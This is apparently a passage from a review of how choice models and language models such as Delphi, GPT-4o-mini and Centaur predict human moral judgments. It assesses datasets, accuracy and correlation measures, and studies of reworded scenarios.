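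Kim and colleagues also found that, in 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American players, answers tended to take longer when the model gave each option a probability close to one half. They had not used response times to fit the model, so this is some independent evidence that a small difference in scores corresponds to a hard choice. It is not conclusive, since a dilemma might take longer for other reasons, such as having more characters to look at.

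When each person has given hundreds of answers, pooling is less necessary, but individual models may not do much better. Sheraz and colleagues compared individual and pooled models on kidney surveys, keeping only respondents with at least 300 answers. With XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, individual models predicted 91.9 percent of choices in the first survey and a pooled model predicted 91.5 percent. In the second survey, the pooled model did slightly better, predicting 90.9 percent against 89.9 percent. Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models perform better, but these figures only weakly support that. The first survey's inputs also included the respondent's city and the time of day, which may have allowed the pooled model to tell some respondents apart and so made the comparison less clear.

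### Finding what a simple model misses

More data can make the weights more precise, but it cannot correct a weighted sum that leaves out something people care about. Researchers usually look for such omissions by examining the cases where the model's predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, found that this can mislead researchers when the dataset is very large.

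One study examined 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Its choice model made its largest error on a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The model predicted that 11.5 percent of players would let the car kill the people, but according to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 players did. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 percent of players chose to kill the people, so the 99.4 percent figure is weak evidence that players care more about pets than people.

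Agrawal and colleagues regard the odd figure as noise. A true rate of about 17 percent would almost never appear as 99 percent among 649 players by chance, so a recording fault or one person playing many times seems more likely than ordinary sampling noise. Either way, a theory of moral judgment should not have to explain the figure.

Their solution was to compare the choice model with a neural network instead of the raw data. Let f(x) be the true tendency to choose one side in dilemma x, let the data be f(x) plus random noise with variance σ², and let g(x) be the choice model's prediction. Then

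average of (data − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ².

The first term on the right is the error that researchers want to find, and the second is noise that obscures it. Replacing the data with a network's prediction removes the noise term but adds terms for the network's own errors. With enough training data, these become smaller than the noise, and the large gaps that remain between the network's predictions and the choice model's are mostly cases that a better theory could have predicted. The method is called scientific regret minimization because it aims to reduce these avoidable errors, which are known as "regret". It can't reveal errors that the network and the choice model share, because their predictions don't differ in those cases.

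The network had over three thousand adjustable numbers, while the starting choice model had 22. It did worse than the choice model on small datasets and overtook it on large ones. Agrawal and colleagues then read through the dilemmas where the two differed most, looked for a common theme, added a feature to the choice model to represent it, and repeated the process. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out decisions:

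| Model | Test choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| A value for each kind of character only | 71.9% |
| Both together (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts between the groups | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

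The six contrasts were humans against animals, old against young, more against fewer, male against female, fat against fit, and high against low status. The contrast between humans and animals, for example, adds a bonus for the human side to the values of the individual characters. This fixes the error about the pregnant woman and the cat. Later rounds added contrasts for pregnant women and doctors, split age into finer steps, and let the effect of one feature depend on another.

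The Moral Machine's designers built its dilemmas around the same six contrasts but did not tell the players. Agrawal and colleagues take their results to show that players noticed the contrasts anyway. Giving the neural network the contrasts as extra inputs improved its predictions only on the smaller datasets. With plenty of data, its internal layers apparently already computed something equivalent.

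Together, the additions raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. There was little room for improvement because players often disagreed about the same dilemma. A table of the most common answer to each dilemma would have matched only 80.4 percent of choices, and that figure is too high because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it on the same data that supplied the answers. The additions also corrected large errors in recognisable kinds of dilemma, which matters more for a theory of how people judge than the small overall gain in accuracy.

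Features that researchers find by searching through errors may fit one dataset but not others. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three of their findings in preregistered experiments with new participants. The first finding was that the bonus for humans over animals largely does not apply to criminals. When participants chose between saving a person and a dog, they saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

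The second finding was about children who cross illegally. Suppose participants choose between saving a girl and an old woman, and researchers then add an adult woman to each side. A weighted sum predicts no change, because the added values cancel out. But in the original data, when the girl's side was crossing illegally, this addition made players less willing to save that side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children, but not adults, who break the rules. In the new experiment, they found three of the four differences they had predicted, and no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they had predicted none.

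The third finding was that, in scenes without a crossing signal, participants treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as about halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally. They treated a man or a large person in its path almost like someone crossing illegally. All eight predictions in this experiment held.

These experiments are better evidence of covariation than accuracy on held-out cases is, because the researchers changed one element at a time and predicted the effect on people's choices. But they concern the choices of groups, so they do not show that any one participant's verdicts would change in this way. They also do not show whether participants add up values or apply rules that produce the same choices.

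### Comparing outcomes, and adding people's explanations

All these models learn from choices about who should live. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked a different kind of question. Their respondents compared the overall results of two ways of allocating donor hearts. Each result had six figures:

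- the average years of life gained per donor heart;
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list;
- the share of waiting patients who get a heart within a year;
- the transplant rate for patients from poor communities;
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match;
- the average distance that a heart travels.

The researchers argue that choices between patients mix up ends and means. Someone may favour younger patients only because she thinks this will save more years of life, and she may be wrong about that. If the question is about outcomes instead, she doesn't have to guess what her choice would lead to.

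The model is again a weighted sum, but the program chooses each question to narrow down the weights that are still possible after the earlier answers. Each answer rules out all the weights that would have favoured the other option. This took about 40 questions per person. The researchers then tested the weights on another ten questions, chosen at random.

For 26 respondents, the weighted sum predicted 75.8 percent of the test answers, or 80.0 percent excluding the "too close to call" answers. An earlier version of the paper, with 22 respondents, reported 82.7 percent, so the estimate is not very settled. In that version, accuracy rose to 94.8 percent if the researchers forgave errors where the model's two scores were within 0.1 of each other, so most of the errors were near-ties by the model's scores.

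Thirteen of the 26 respondents also explained their priorities in their own words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations to a language model and tried several ways of using it to predict the answers. None did better than the weighted sum, which predicted 82.3 percent of these respondents' test answers correctly, compared with 79.2 percent for the best method with a language model. With ten test questions each, the difference is four answers out of 130, too few to show that the language model made predictions worse. Predictions may not have improved because 40 well-chosen questions had already revealed most of what the explanations contained.

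The researchers then averaged the respondents' weights, which is only one way to combine them, and designed an allocation policy to fit the averages. In simulations with historical data, the policy achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight, while the current American policy achieved 66 percent. These percentages measure how well each policy performs under the averaged weights, not whether the weights accurately describe what respondents believe.

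Some beliefs do not fit into the six figures. Ruth's belief about what people deserve, for example, concerns neither how many patients survive nor how far a heart travels. She could state it in a written explanation, but no set of weights on these outcomes could represent it.

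## Models that learn from written descriptions

A written description can include facts that the designers of a survey with fixed features didn't think to include, such as a doctor's warning that a patient ignored. But nobody tells the model which facts matter, so it has to learn both how to find the relevant features in the text and how much weight to give them.

A choice model receives the number of dependents as a number, and training only has to find its weight, whereas a language model receives text. It converts each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists in many successive layers according to the surrounding words. After a few layers, the numbers for "hitting" in "hitting the hay" differ from those in "hitting the wall". The model uses the final numbers to calculate the probability of each possible answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights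 to make the annotators' answers more probable, the same maximum-likelihood method that researchers use for kidney choices. The lists of numbers contain features that researchers did not choose and cannot easily identify.

### Where the descriptions and verdicts come from

Much of the training material comes from a few datasets built in 2020 and 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how three of them were made.

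For Social Chemistry, annotators read roughly 104,000 everyday situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums. In response, they wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, each combining an action with a judgment, for example that running the blender at 5am is rude. Annotators chose what to comment on, so the dataset contains only the judgments that occurred to them.

ETHICS is a set of tests for language models. In its section on commonsense morality, a character describes something they did, and a label indicates whether it was wrong. The designers deliberately left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

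Moral Stories starts from norms in Social Chemistry. For each norm, an annotator wrote a short story with one action that follows the norm and another that breaks it. The labels "good" and "bad" reflect which of these two actions the annotator was writing, not a reader's verdict on the finished story.

The fourth dataset, Scruples, contains an online community's judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes. The Scruples paper also trains models to predict how people's judgments of an anecdote are split, rather than a single right answer.

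Leaving contested cases out of a dataset raises models' scores. Suppose everyone agrees on 80 percent of the cases and people split 60 to 40 on the rest. A model that gives one answer per case can match at most 92 percent of individual verdicts, because even the majority answer fails to match 40 percent of the verdicts on the contested fifth. If the designers drop those cases, the same model can reach 100 percent even though its predictions have not improved. High accuracy on ETHICS therefore shows that a model can recognise acts that nearly everyone condemns, but is little evidence of how well it predicts verdicts where people disagree.

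### Delphi

The best-known model trained on these datasets is Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Jiang and colleagues published a fuller account in a journal in 2025. Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines the four datasets with a fifth, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, in which annotators marked offensive social media posts.

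| Source | Items in the Norm Bank | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | An annotator's rule of thumb |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Whether the writer's task was to follow or break a norm |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Which of two situations is more acceptable |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Whether a post is offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Whether an uncontroversial act is wrong |

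The total of about 1.7 million items is larger than the number of separate judgments people made, because a program turned each rule of thumb into several items by rephrasing it as a question, adding the original situation or reversing the judgment. For example, one rule produced both "it is kind to protect the feelings of others," labeled as a statement to accept, and "it is rude to protect the feelings of others," labeled as one to reject. Each Social Chemistry rule produced about five items on average.

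Delphi is a fine-tuned version of T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Before the moral training, T5-11B had extra training on questions about everyday life, because moral judgments often depend on practical knowledge. For example, judging whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen. The extra training barely changed the scores.

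When the input is a situation, Delphi outputs a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". "Discretionary" means the choice is up to the person. When the input is a moral statement, Delphi outputs agreement or disagreement.

The accuracy that Jiang and colleagues emphasise is 92.8 percent on held-out items. This is the average of two figures, 91.2 percent for situations and 94.3 percent for statements, and both come from human raters. Three annotators read each of Delphi's phrases, and the majority decided whether it was plausible. The preprint also compares Delphi's labels with the recorded ones:

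| Labels matched | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 without examples | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situations: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| Situations: bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 52.3% | 66.1% |
| Statements: agree or disagree | 98.0% | 82.2% | 68.1% | 50.0% |

About two-thirds of Delphi's errors in the first row disappear in the second, so most were about whether an act is good or merely a matter of choice. The score for statements is the least informative because many of the false statements were made by automatically reversing common norms.

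GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was 60.2 percent accurate across situations and statements together when given no examples. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached 79.4 and 79.5 percent, also without examples. Jiang and colleagues take the gap between Delphi and these models as evidence that general training is not enough and that developers need to teach models morality explicitly. But GPT-3 scored 82.8 percent when its input included 30 solved examples, better than GPT-4 without any. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model right from wrong, so they probably showed it what sort of answers the Norm Bank contains. Part of Delphi's advantage is therefore likely to come from familiarity with the dataset's conventions. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to how current models would do.

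A test with less training data supports the same reading. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller version of T5 on only 0.1 percent of the training items, or about 1,400, and it reached 86.9 percent accuracy. Training on the full dataset raised this to 93.2 percent. The model must have learned most of what it needed from its earlier training on ordinary text, which is full of people praising, blaming and making excuses. The kind of example also mattered. A 1 percent sample that included situations with added context gave 89.7 percent accuracy, while a set seven times larger without such context gave 87.1 percent.

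### Changing a few words

Changing a few words of a description tests for covariation more directly than held-out items do. Jiang and colleagues give these examples of Delphi's answers:

| Situation | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | It's rude |
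| The same, but you live in the middle of nowhere | It's okay |
| The same, but your neighbours are in town | It's rude |

A crude program that gave each word a moral score could produce the same answers to the bear examples if "save" scored high enough to outweigh "killing" and "please" did not. The lawn examples are better evidence, because "the middle of nowhere" is neither good nor bad in itself. It matters only because nobody would hear the mower, and the description does not mention noise or neighbours. Delphi also gave "hitting the hay" a positive label and "hitting the wall" a negative one. Schröder and colleagues worry that language models give similar answers to similar wording, but Delphi did not do so for these pairs.

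For a more systematic test, the researchers wrote 259 situations by starting with a simple act and adding or changing details. Delphi was 88.7 percent accurate, compared with 72.6 percent for GPT-3 with 30 examples in its input and 75.4 percent with three. The journal article reports Delphi's lead as 16.1 points, based on the lower GPT-3 score; its lead over the higher score is 13.3 points.

Jiang and colleagues also compared how Delphi's and the participants' answers shifted when the researchers added context to a simple situation. The answers always shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5 percent of cases the size of the shift also matched. This is evidence that Delphi's answers covary with moral verdicts, but only with those of a group and over a few hundred situations that the researchers wrote themselves.

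Parts of ETHICS use a stricter standard, in which items come in groups of four or five with small differences in wording, and a model gets credit for a group only if it labels every item correctly. After fine-tuning on 100 examples per task, Delphi got credit for 49.6 percent of the groups about duties and 55.6 percent of those about justice. On harder versions of the tests, these figures fell to 31.0 and 43.3 percent. A model that labelled 84 percent of single items correctly, with errors falling at random, would get credit for about half the groups of four. Delphi could therefore have been fairly accurate on single items while often mislabelling at least one item in a group.

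### What the public found

The researchers put Delphi online, and users typed in over four million queries. Almost immediately, people posted bad answers on social media, so the researchers changed the website to make clear that Delphi was only a research demonstration and updated the software to prevent racist and sexist answers. Queries that Delphi got wrong included "black people walking towards you at night" and "mass genocide for greater good". It may have got the second one wrong because it had learned from examples like the bear that a good purpose can excuse a bad act, but not how good the purpose has to be.

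Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people. This produced 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and they counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3 percent overall, 6.07 percent for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent, which suggests that some of the errors reflected whether people actually enjoy a right rather than whether they ought to.

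The human rights test takes its correct answers from the Declaration, not from annotators as the held-out test does. If the annotators shared a prejudice against homeless people, Delphi could fail the human rights test by predicting their verdicts accurately. Delphi's failures show that some of its answers are unjust, assuming everyone has these rights, but they do not show whether it mispredicted anyone's verdicts.

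To reduce such failures, the researchers selected 78,131 of the public's queries, most of them about gender, race or other social identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then retrained the model on these answers and the Norm Bank to produce Delphi+. It failed on 0.7 percent of the human rights statements, about half as many as before, but its failure rate on statements about religious groups rose from 0.22 to 0.44 percent. Its three-label accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed, going from 80.4 to 80.2 percent, so testing only on held-out items would not have revealed the original problem or the improvement.

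### Adding rules from above

Delphi+ still learns entirely from examples. Jiang and colleagues added general rules in another version, Delphi-Hybrid. They drew on Rawls, who came to hold in 1971 that moral theory must "work from both ends", so that principles and judgments can correct each other.

The hybrid first breaks a description into parts and rewords it in several ways. For "shooting a bear to save your child", the parts are "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi then gives a verdict on the original, the rewordings and each part. A second model lists the event's likely causes and effects, and a program uses this list to apply ten rules adapted from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".

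The result is a collection of verdicts, some of which contradict each other. The program decides which ones to keep by maximising

total weight of the verdicts it keeps + number of contradictions it resolves.

It resolves a contradiction by dropping at least one of the two verdicts involved. Delphi's verdicts on the whole description and its rewordings have a weight of 3, while verdicts on parts and verdicts from rules have a weight of 1. The final answer is the majority among the verdicts that remain.

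In an invented example, Delphi approves of "mass genocide for greater good", but its verdict on "mass genocide" is negative, as are three rules. The positive verdict contradicts the other four. Keeping everything scores 7, with 3 for the positive verdict, 4 for the negative ones and nothing for resolved contradictions. Dropping the four negative verdicts also scores 7, with 3 for the positive verdict and 4 for the resolved contradictions. Dropping the positive verdict scores 8, with 4 for the negative verdicts and 4 for the resolved contradictions, so the program discards it and the answer is negative. With only three negative verdicts, all three options would tie at 6.

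The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged queries from the public, but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. The correct answer for each difficult query was the majority verdict of five annotators, so the rules helped the system predict people's judgments there, whether or not they are good moral rules. Researchers can also see which verdicts led to an answer and change a rule they consider mistaken. However, most of the verdicts still come from Delphi, and nobody can inspect its reasons in the same way.

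### Which principles Delphi's answers imply

Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that this rating is consistent with two major moral theories. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they produce, would approve of running over one person to save four. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, might condemn both acts but still consider four deaths worse than one.

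Fraser and colleagues therefore gave the online version of Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral principles. They rephrased the statements in several ways and averaged the results, because Delphi's answers depended on wording. One questionnaire measures concern for individual rights and freedoms, the community, and purity or divine order. Delphi's answers put the most weight on the first. In a second questionnaire, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. In a third, Delphi's answers supported every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and no statement that harming someone for the greater good is acceptable. Fraser and colleagues conclude that this profile resembles the outlook of young, educated, liberal Westerners, the sort of people who supplied most of the labels.

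If these principles guided Delphi's verdicts on cases, they should predict them. Fraser and colleagues checked this with short stories from psychological experiments:

- In eight dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others, Delphi rejected the sacrifice every time, as they expected.
- In the trolley problem, Delphi accepted pulling the switch, which they had not expected, and rejected pushing the large man.
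- In five stories about harmless but disgusting acts, such as a family eating their dog after a car killed it, they expected approval. Delphi condemned all five.
- In 16 stories about merely odd behaviour, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, Delphi condemned 11. People had given these stories an average of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

The trolley answers are not strong evidence of inconsistency. Most people give the same pair of answers, and Mikhail's distinction between means and side effects would account for both. The problem is also so famous that it was probably in the base model's training text.

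The last two results count more strongly against the idea that concern for individual rights and harm drives Delphi's answers, since nobody is harmed in these stories. The Norm Bank may partly explain the results. Jiang and colleagues deliberately mixed moral norms with social conventions in it because they saw no coherent line between the two, and the label "bad" covers acts that annotators called rude as well as those they called wrong. But people in the study that the salad stories come from did distinguish the strange from the immoral, and Delphi mostly failed to predict that distinction.

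Delphi also gave contradictory answers to general statements. It gave negative answers both to the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to tradition and to the claim that such an action may be wrong. Rejecting the first claim means accepting the second. Delphi's answers to questionnaires are therefore weak evidence that it has stable principles, and even weaker evidence of the grounds for its verdicts on particular cases. People are also inconsistent, but they usually have some view about tradition that doesn't change with a small change of wording.

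### Predicting one person's verdict

For the query "aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi answered "it's murder", and a later version answered "it's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59 percent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 39 percent thought it should be illegal. Legal views are not quite the same as moral ones, but on any estimate each of Delphi's answers mispredicts the views of a large share of the population. Fraser and colleagues suspect that settling on one label for each case removed minority views from the training data.

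One alternative is to predict how opinion divides, as Scruples does. But a model needs some information about an individual to predict her verdict.

In 2022, Davani and colleagues treated each annotator's labels as a separate task for one shared network. It learns to interpret the text using everyone's data, then makes a separate prediction for each annotator. Another method gives each person a list of numbers, which training adjusts to help predict that person's answers. Also in 2022, Plepi and colleagues tried to predict individual verdicts in Reddit discussions, where usernames link each judgment to the person who made it.

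The more people disagree about cases, the more a model can gain from information about the person judging. In the invented dataset above, a model that gives one answer per case can match at most 92 percent of individual verdicts, so this information can raise the maximum by at most eight points. On the contested fifth of cases, it can raise the maximum from 60 percent to 100. If everyone agrees, as they are meant to on the cases in ETHICS, it can't help. Researchers therefore need the contested cases that ETHICS leaves out to test whether a model has learned anything about individuals.

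They also need to know which annotator gave which answer. Delphi's Norm Bank combines existing datasets. Its creators had no direct access to the original annotators and could describe those annotators' views only through the demographic summaries in earlier papers.

A Moral Machine player's 13 dilemmas might not include a doctor, even though the game has only twenty kinds of character. Written descriptions make this problem worse because everyday situations vary without limit, so each annotator will have judged only a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative sample. If Ruth had labelled only quarrels between neighbours, a model would have to use the verdicts of annotators who had agreed with her about the quarrels to predict her verdict on a heavy drinker's transplant.

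## How closely predictions match people's verdicts

Researchers report the success of moral models in several ways, so the numbers are not comparable. Delphi's 92.8 percent is the share of its answers that human raters found plausible, while the kidney models' 90 percent is the share of choices they predicted correctly. Studies of general language models usually report a correlation, often above 0.9. The same predictions can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

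In many experiments, researchers ask a language model how wrong an act is, as they would ask a person, and treat its answer as a prediction of people's average answer. When the two differ, the model might still have estimated people's average correctly had they asked for that estimate instead.

### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted verdict matches the recorded one. It suits verdicts given as choices or labels, but it depends on how common each answer is. If 90 percent of the acts in a test are acceptable, a program that always outputs "acceptable" scores 90 percent.

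When people give ratings, researchers usually report the correlation between the predictions and people's average ratings:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is people's average rating of an act, y is the predicted rating, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all acts. The correlation is 1 when the pairs of ratings lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

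Suppose people rate three acts on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and their average ratings are −2, 0 and 2. A model predicts −4, 0 and 4. The top of the formula is 8 + 0 + 8 = 16 and the bottom is √(8 × 32) = 16, so the correlation is 1, even though two of the three predictions are off by two points. The mean absolute error does capture these misses, because it is their average size, (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.33. Some studies instead report the mean squared error, which gives large misses more influence and is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67 here.

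| Predictions for acts rated −2, 0 and 2 | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| −4, 0, 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| −1, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The last set of predictions has the lowest correlation and the smallest error. Correlation is still useful because it indicates how good the predictions could be after the best rescaling. For example, if a model's ratings are always twice as extreme as people's, a researcher can halve them. But finding the right rescaling requires human ratings of similar acts, and a rescaling that works for one set of acts may not work for another.

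All these figures compare averages, which don't show how much people disagree. Suppose half of a group rates an act −2 and the other half rates it 2. A model that always answers 0 matches the average but nobody's actual rating. To detect this, researchers compare the whole distribution of answers. The total variation distance is the share of predicted answers that must move to match the real distribution. It is 1 in this example because every predicted answer is wrong. The earth mover's distance also counts how far the answers must move. Here it is 2, since each answer must move two points.

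### A correlation of .95

In 2023, Danica Dillion and three co-authors compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings from earlier psychological studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The correlation was .95 and held across age groups and genders, according to Schröder and colleagues. Dillion's team saw potential for language models to replace human participants, at least in structured tasks like this one.

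A correlation this high is easy to reach if the acts are either clearly good or clearly bad. Schröder and colleagues published new human ratings for 30 of these scenarios. Sixteen have averages between 2.4 and 3.4, and the other fourteen have averages between −3.5 and −1.9. Rating every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would give a correlation of .99 with these averages. The language models that Schröder and colleagues tested reached .97 to .99 on the same scenarios, which shows that the models can sort good acts from bad ones, but not that they can tell how good or bad people find them. The full set of 464 includes milder acts and is probably a harder test, though its clearly good and clearly bad acts will still have raised the correlation somewhat.

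Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which Matthew Grizzard and co-authors compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

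Schröder and colleagues' data show the same tendency. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2024, gave a more extreme rating than the average person for 29 of the 30 scenarios. This is the error in the first row of the table above, and rescaling could remove much of it.

Grizzard's team also found that one of the two models used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, whereas people's averages took 57 different values. This is partly because each model score was a single answer, while an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value even if each person picks a whole number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, and rescaling can't separate situations that have the same score.

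### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the match would hold when the meaning of the scenarios changed. They changed a few words in each of the 30 scenarios, sometimes only a single letter, to describe a different act in almost the same text. They recruited 400 Americans online, and the 374 who passed an attention check rated either the original or the reworded versions. The instructions warned that some of the behaviours might seem bizarre and asked participants to rate them anyway. The models received the same instructions, along with sample scenarios and their ratings, and the researchers averaged ten answers from each model.

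| Original act | Reworded act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
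| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour | On an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | A tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

People's average rating crossed from one side of zero to the other in eight of the 30 pairs. GPT-4o-mini's never did.

The other models were GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama that Binz, Akata and colleagues trained to predict human behaviour (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments, wrote out each experiment as text, and fine-tuned Llama to predict the participants' responses. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15 percent of the originals.

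Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on held-out participants and scored it by average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the choices people actually make. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the fine-tuning 0.58, and established psychological models 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with about 56 percent for Llama. Centaur also did well on several kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including one on moral decisions. Binz and colleagues claim that it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language, so the reworded scenarios are a fair test of that claim.

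| | Correlation with people, original acts | Correlation with people, reworded acts | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

Centaur did no better than the model it came from, so its training on other experiments apparently did not help here. Most of that training was on quite different tasks, such as learning which of several options gives the highest reward. In most of Binz and colleagues' tests, the model could also use a participant's earlier choices.

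Correlations around .5 or .6 are close to what a model could get by ignoring the rewording. People's ratings of the original acts correlate at .54 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, so a program that repeated the human ratings of the originals would have matched GPT-4o-mini and beaten GPT-3.5. Llama and Centaur scored a little higher, but with only 30 scenarios, a lead of .07 or .10 could easily be chance.

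The absolute errors are worse. In the published ratings, GPT-4o-mini's answers differed from people's averages by 0.89 points on the original acts and 2.78 on the reworded ones. People's ratings of the reworded acts moved towards the middle of the scale while GPT-4o-mini's stayed near the ends, so a program that always answered 0 would have been off by only 1.1 points on those acts.

These results show a clear failure of covariation. Schröder and colleagues take them to confirm their view that language models generalise by wording, and they advise psychologists not to replace participants with the models. Their view about wording is slightly overstated even for GPT-4o-mini, whose rating of the traps rose by more than two points when rats replaced cats. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed on average by more than half as much as people's did, although often on different scenarios.

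### The reply

Dillion returned to the question with a new team in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which objects that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense. If people are confused by a scenario such as rescuing a tree from a kitten, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model.

Instead, they took 72 of the earlier scenarios and wrote 72 variations that differed in how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the affected person was, or whether the agent acted intentionally. The 727 participants were representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

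| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, new | Mean squared error, original | Mean squared error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Averaged over the models, the absolute error was only 0.08 points larger for the new scenarios, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was .94 in this study and .53 on Schröder and colleagues' reworded acts, so newer models cannot be the only reason the two studies' results differ. The scenarios must account for most of the difference, perhaps along with how the researchers asked the question.

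The table again shows that correlation doesn't measure the size of a model's errors. GPT-5 and Qwen have the same correlation on the new scenarios, but GPT-5's squared error is almost twice as large. Across all 144 scenarios, GPT-5 was typically off by about one point and Qwen by about three quarters of a point. When Dillion and colleagues randomly split their human raters into two halves, the halves' averages differed by only 0.23 points. The researchers warn that statistically significant errors aren't necessarily a practically important failure. That is fair, but the models' errors are much too large to come from chance variation among the raters.

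Dillion and colleagues also report that GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen showed no significant bias in either direction. Their test averages signed errors, so positive and negative errors cancel out and the test cannot detect the fault that Grizzard's team found. In the example with predictions of −4, 0 and 4, the errors are −2, 0 and 2, which average zero.

### Whether confusion explains the failure

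Dillion and colleagues asked people to rate how confusing the scenarios were. Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for Dillion and colleagues' new ones. People also disagreed more about how moral the acts in the reworded scenarios were, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 compared with 1.30.

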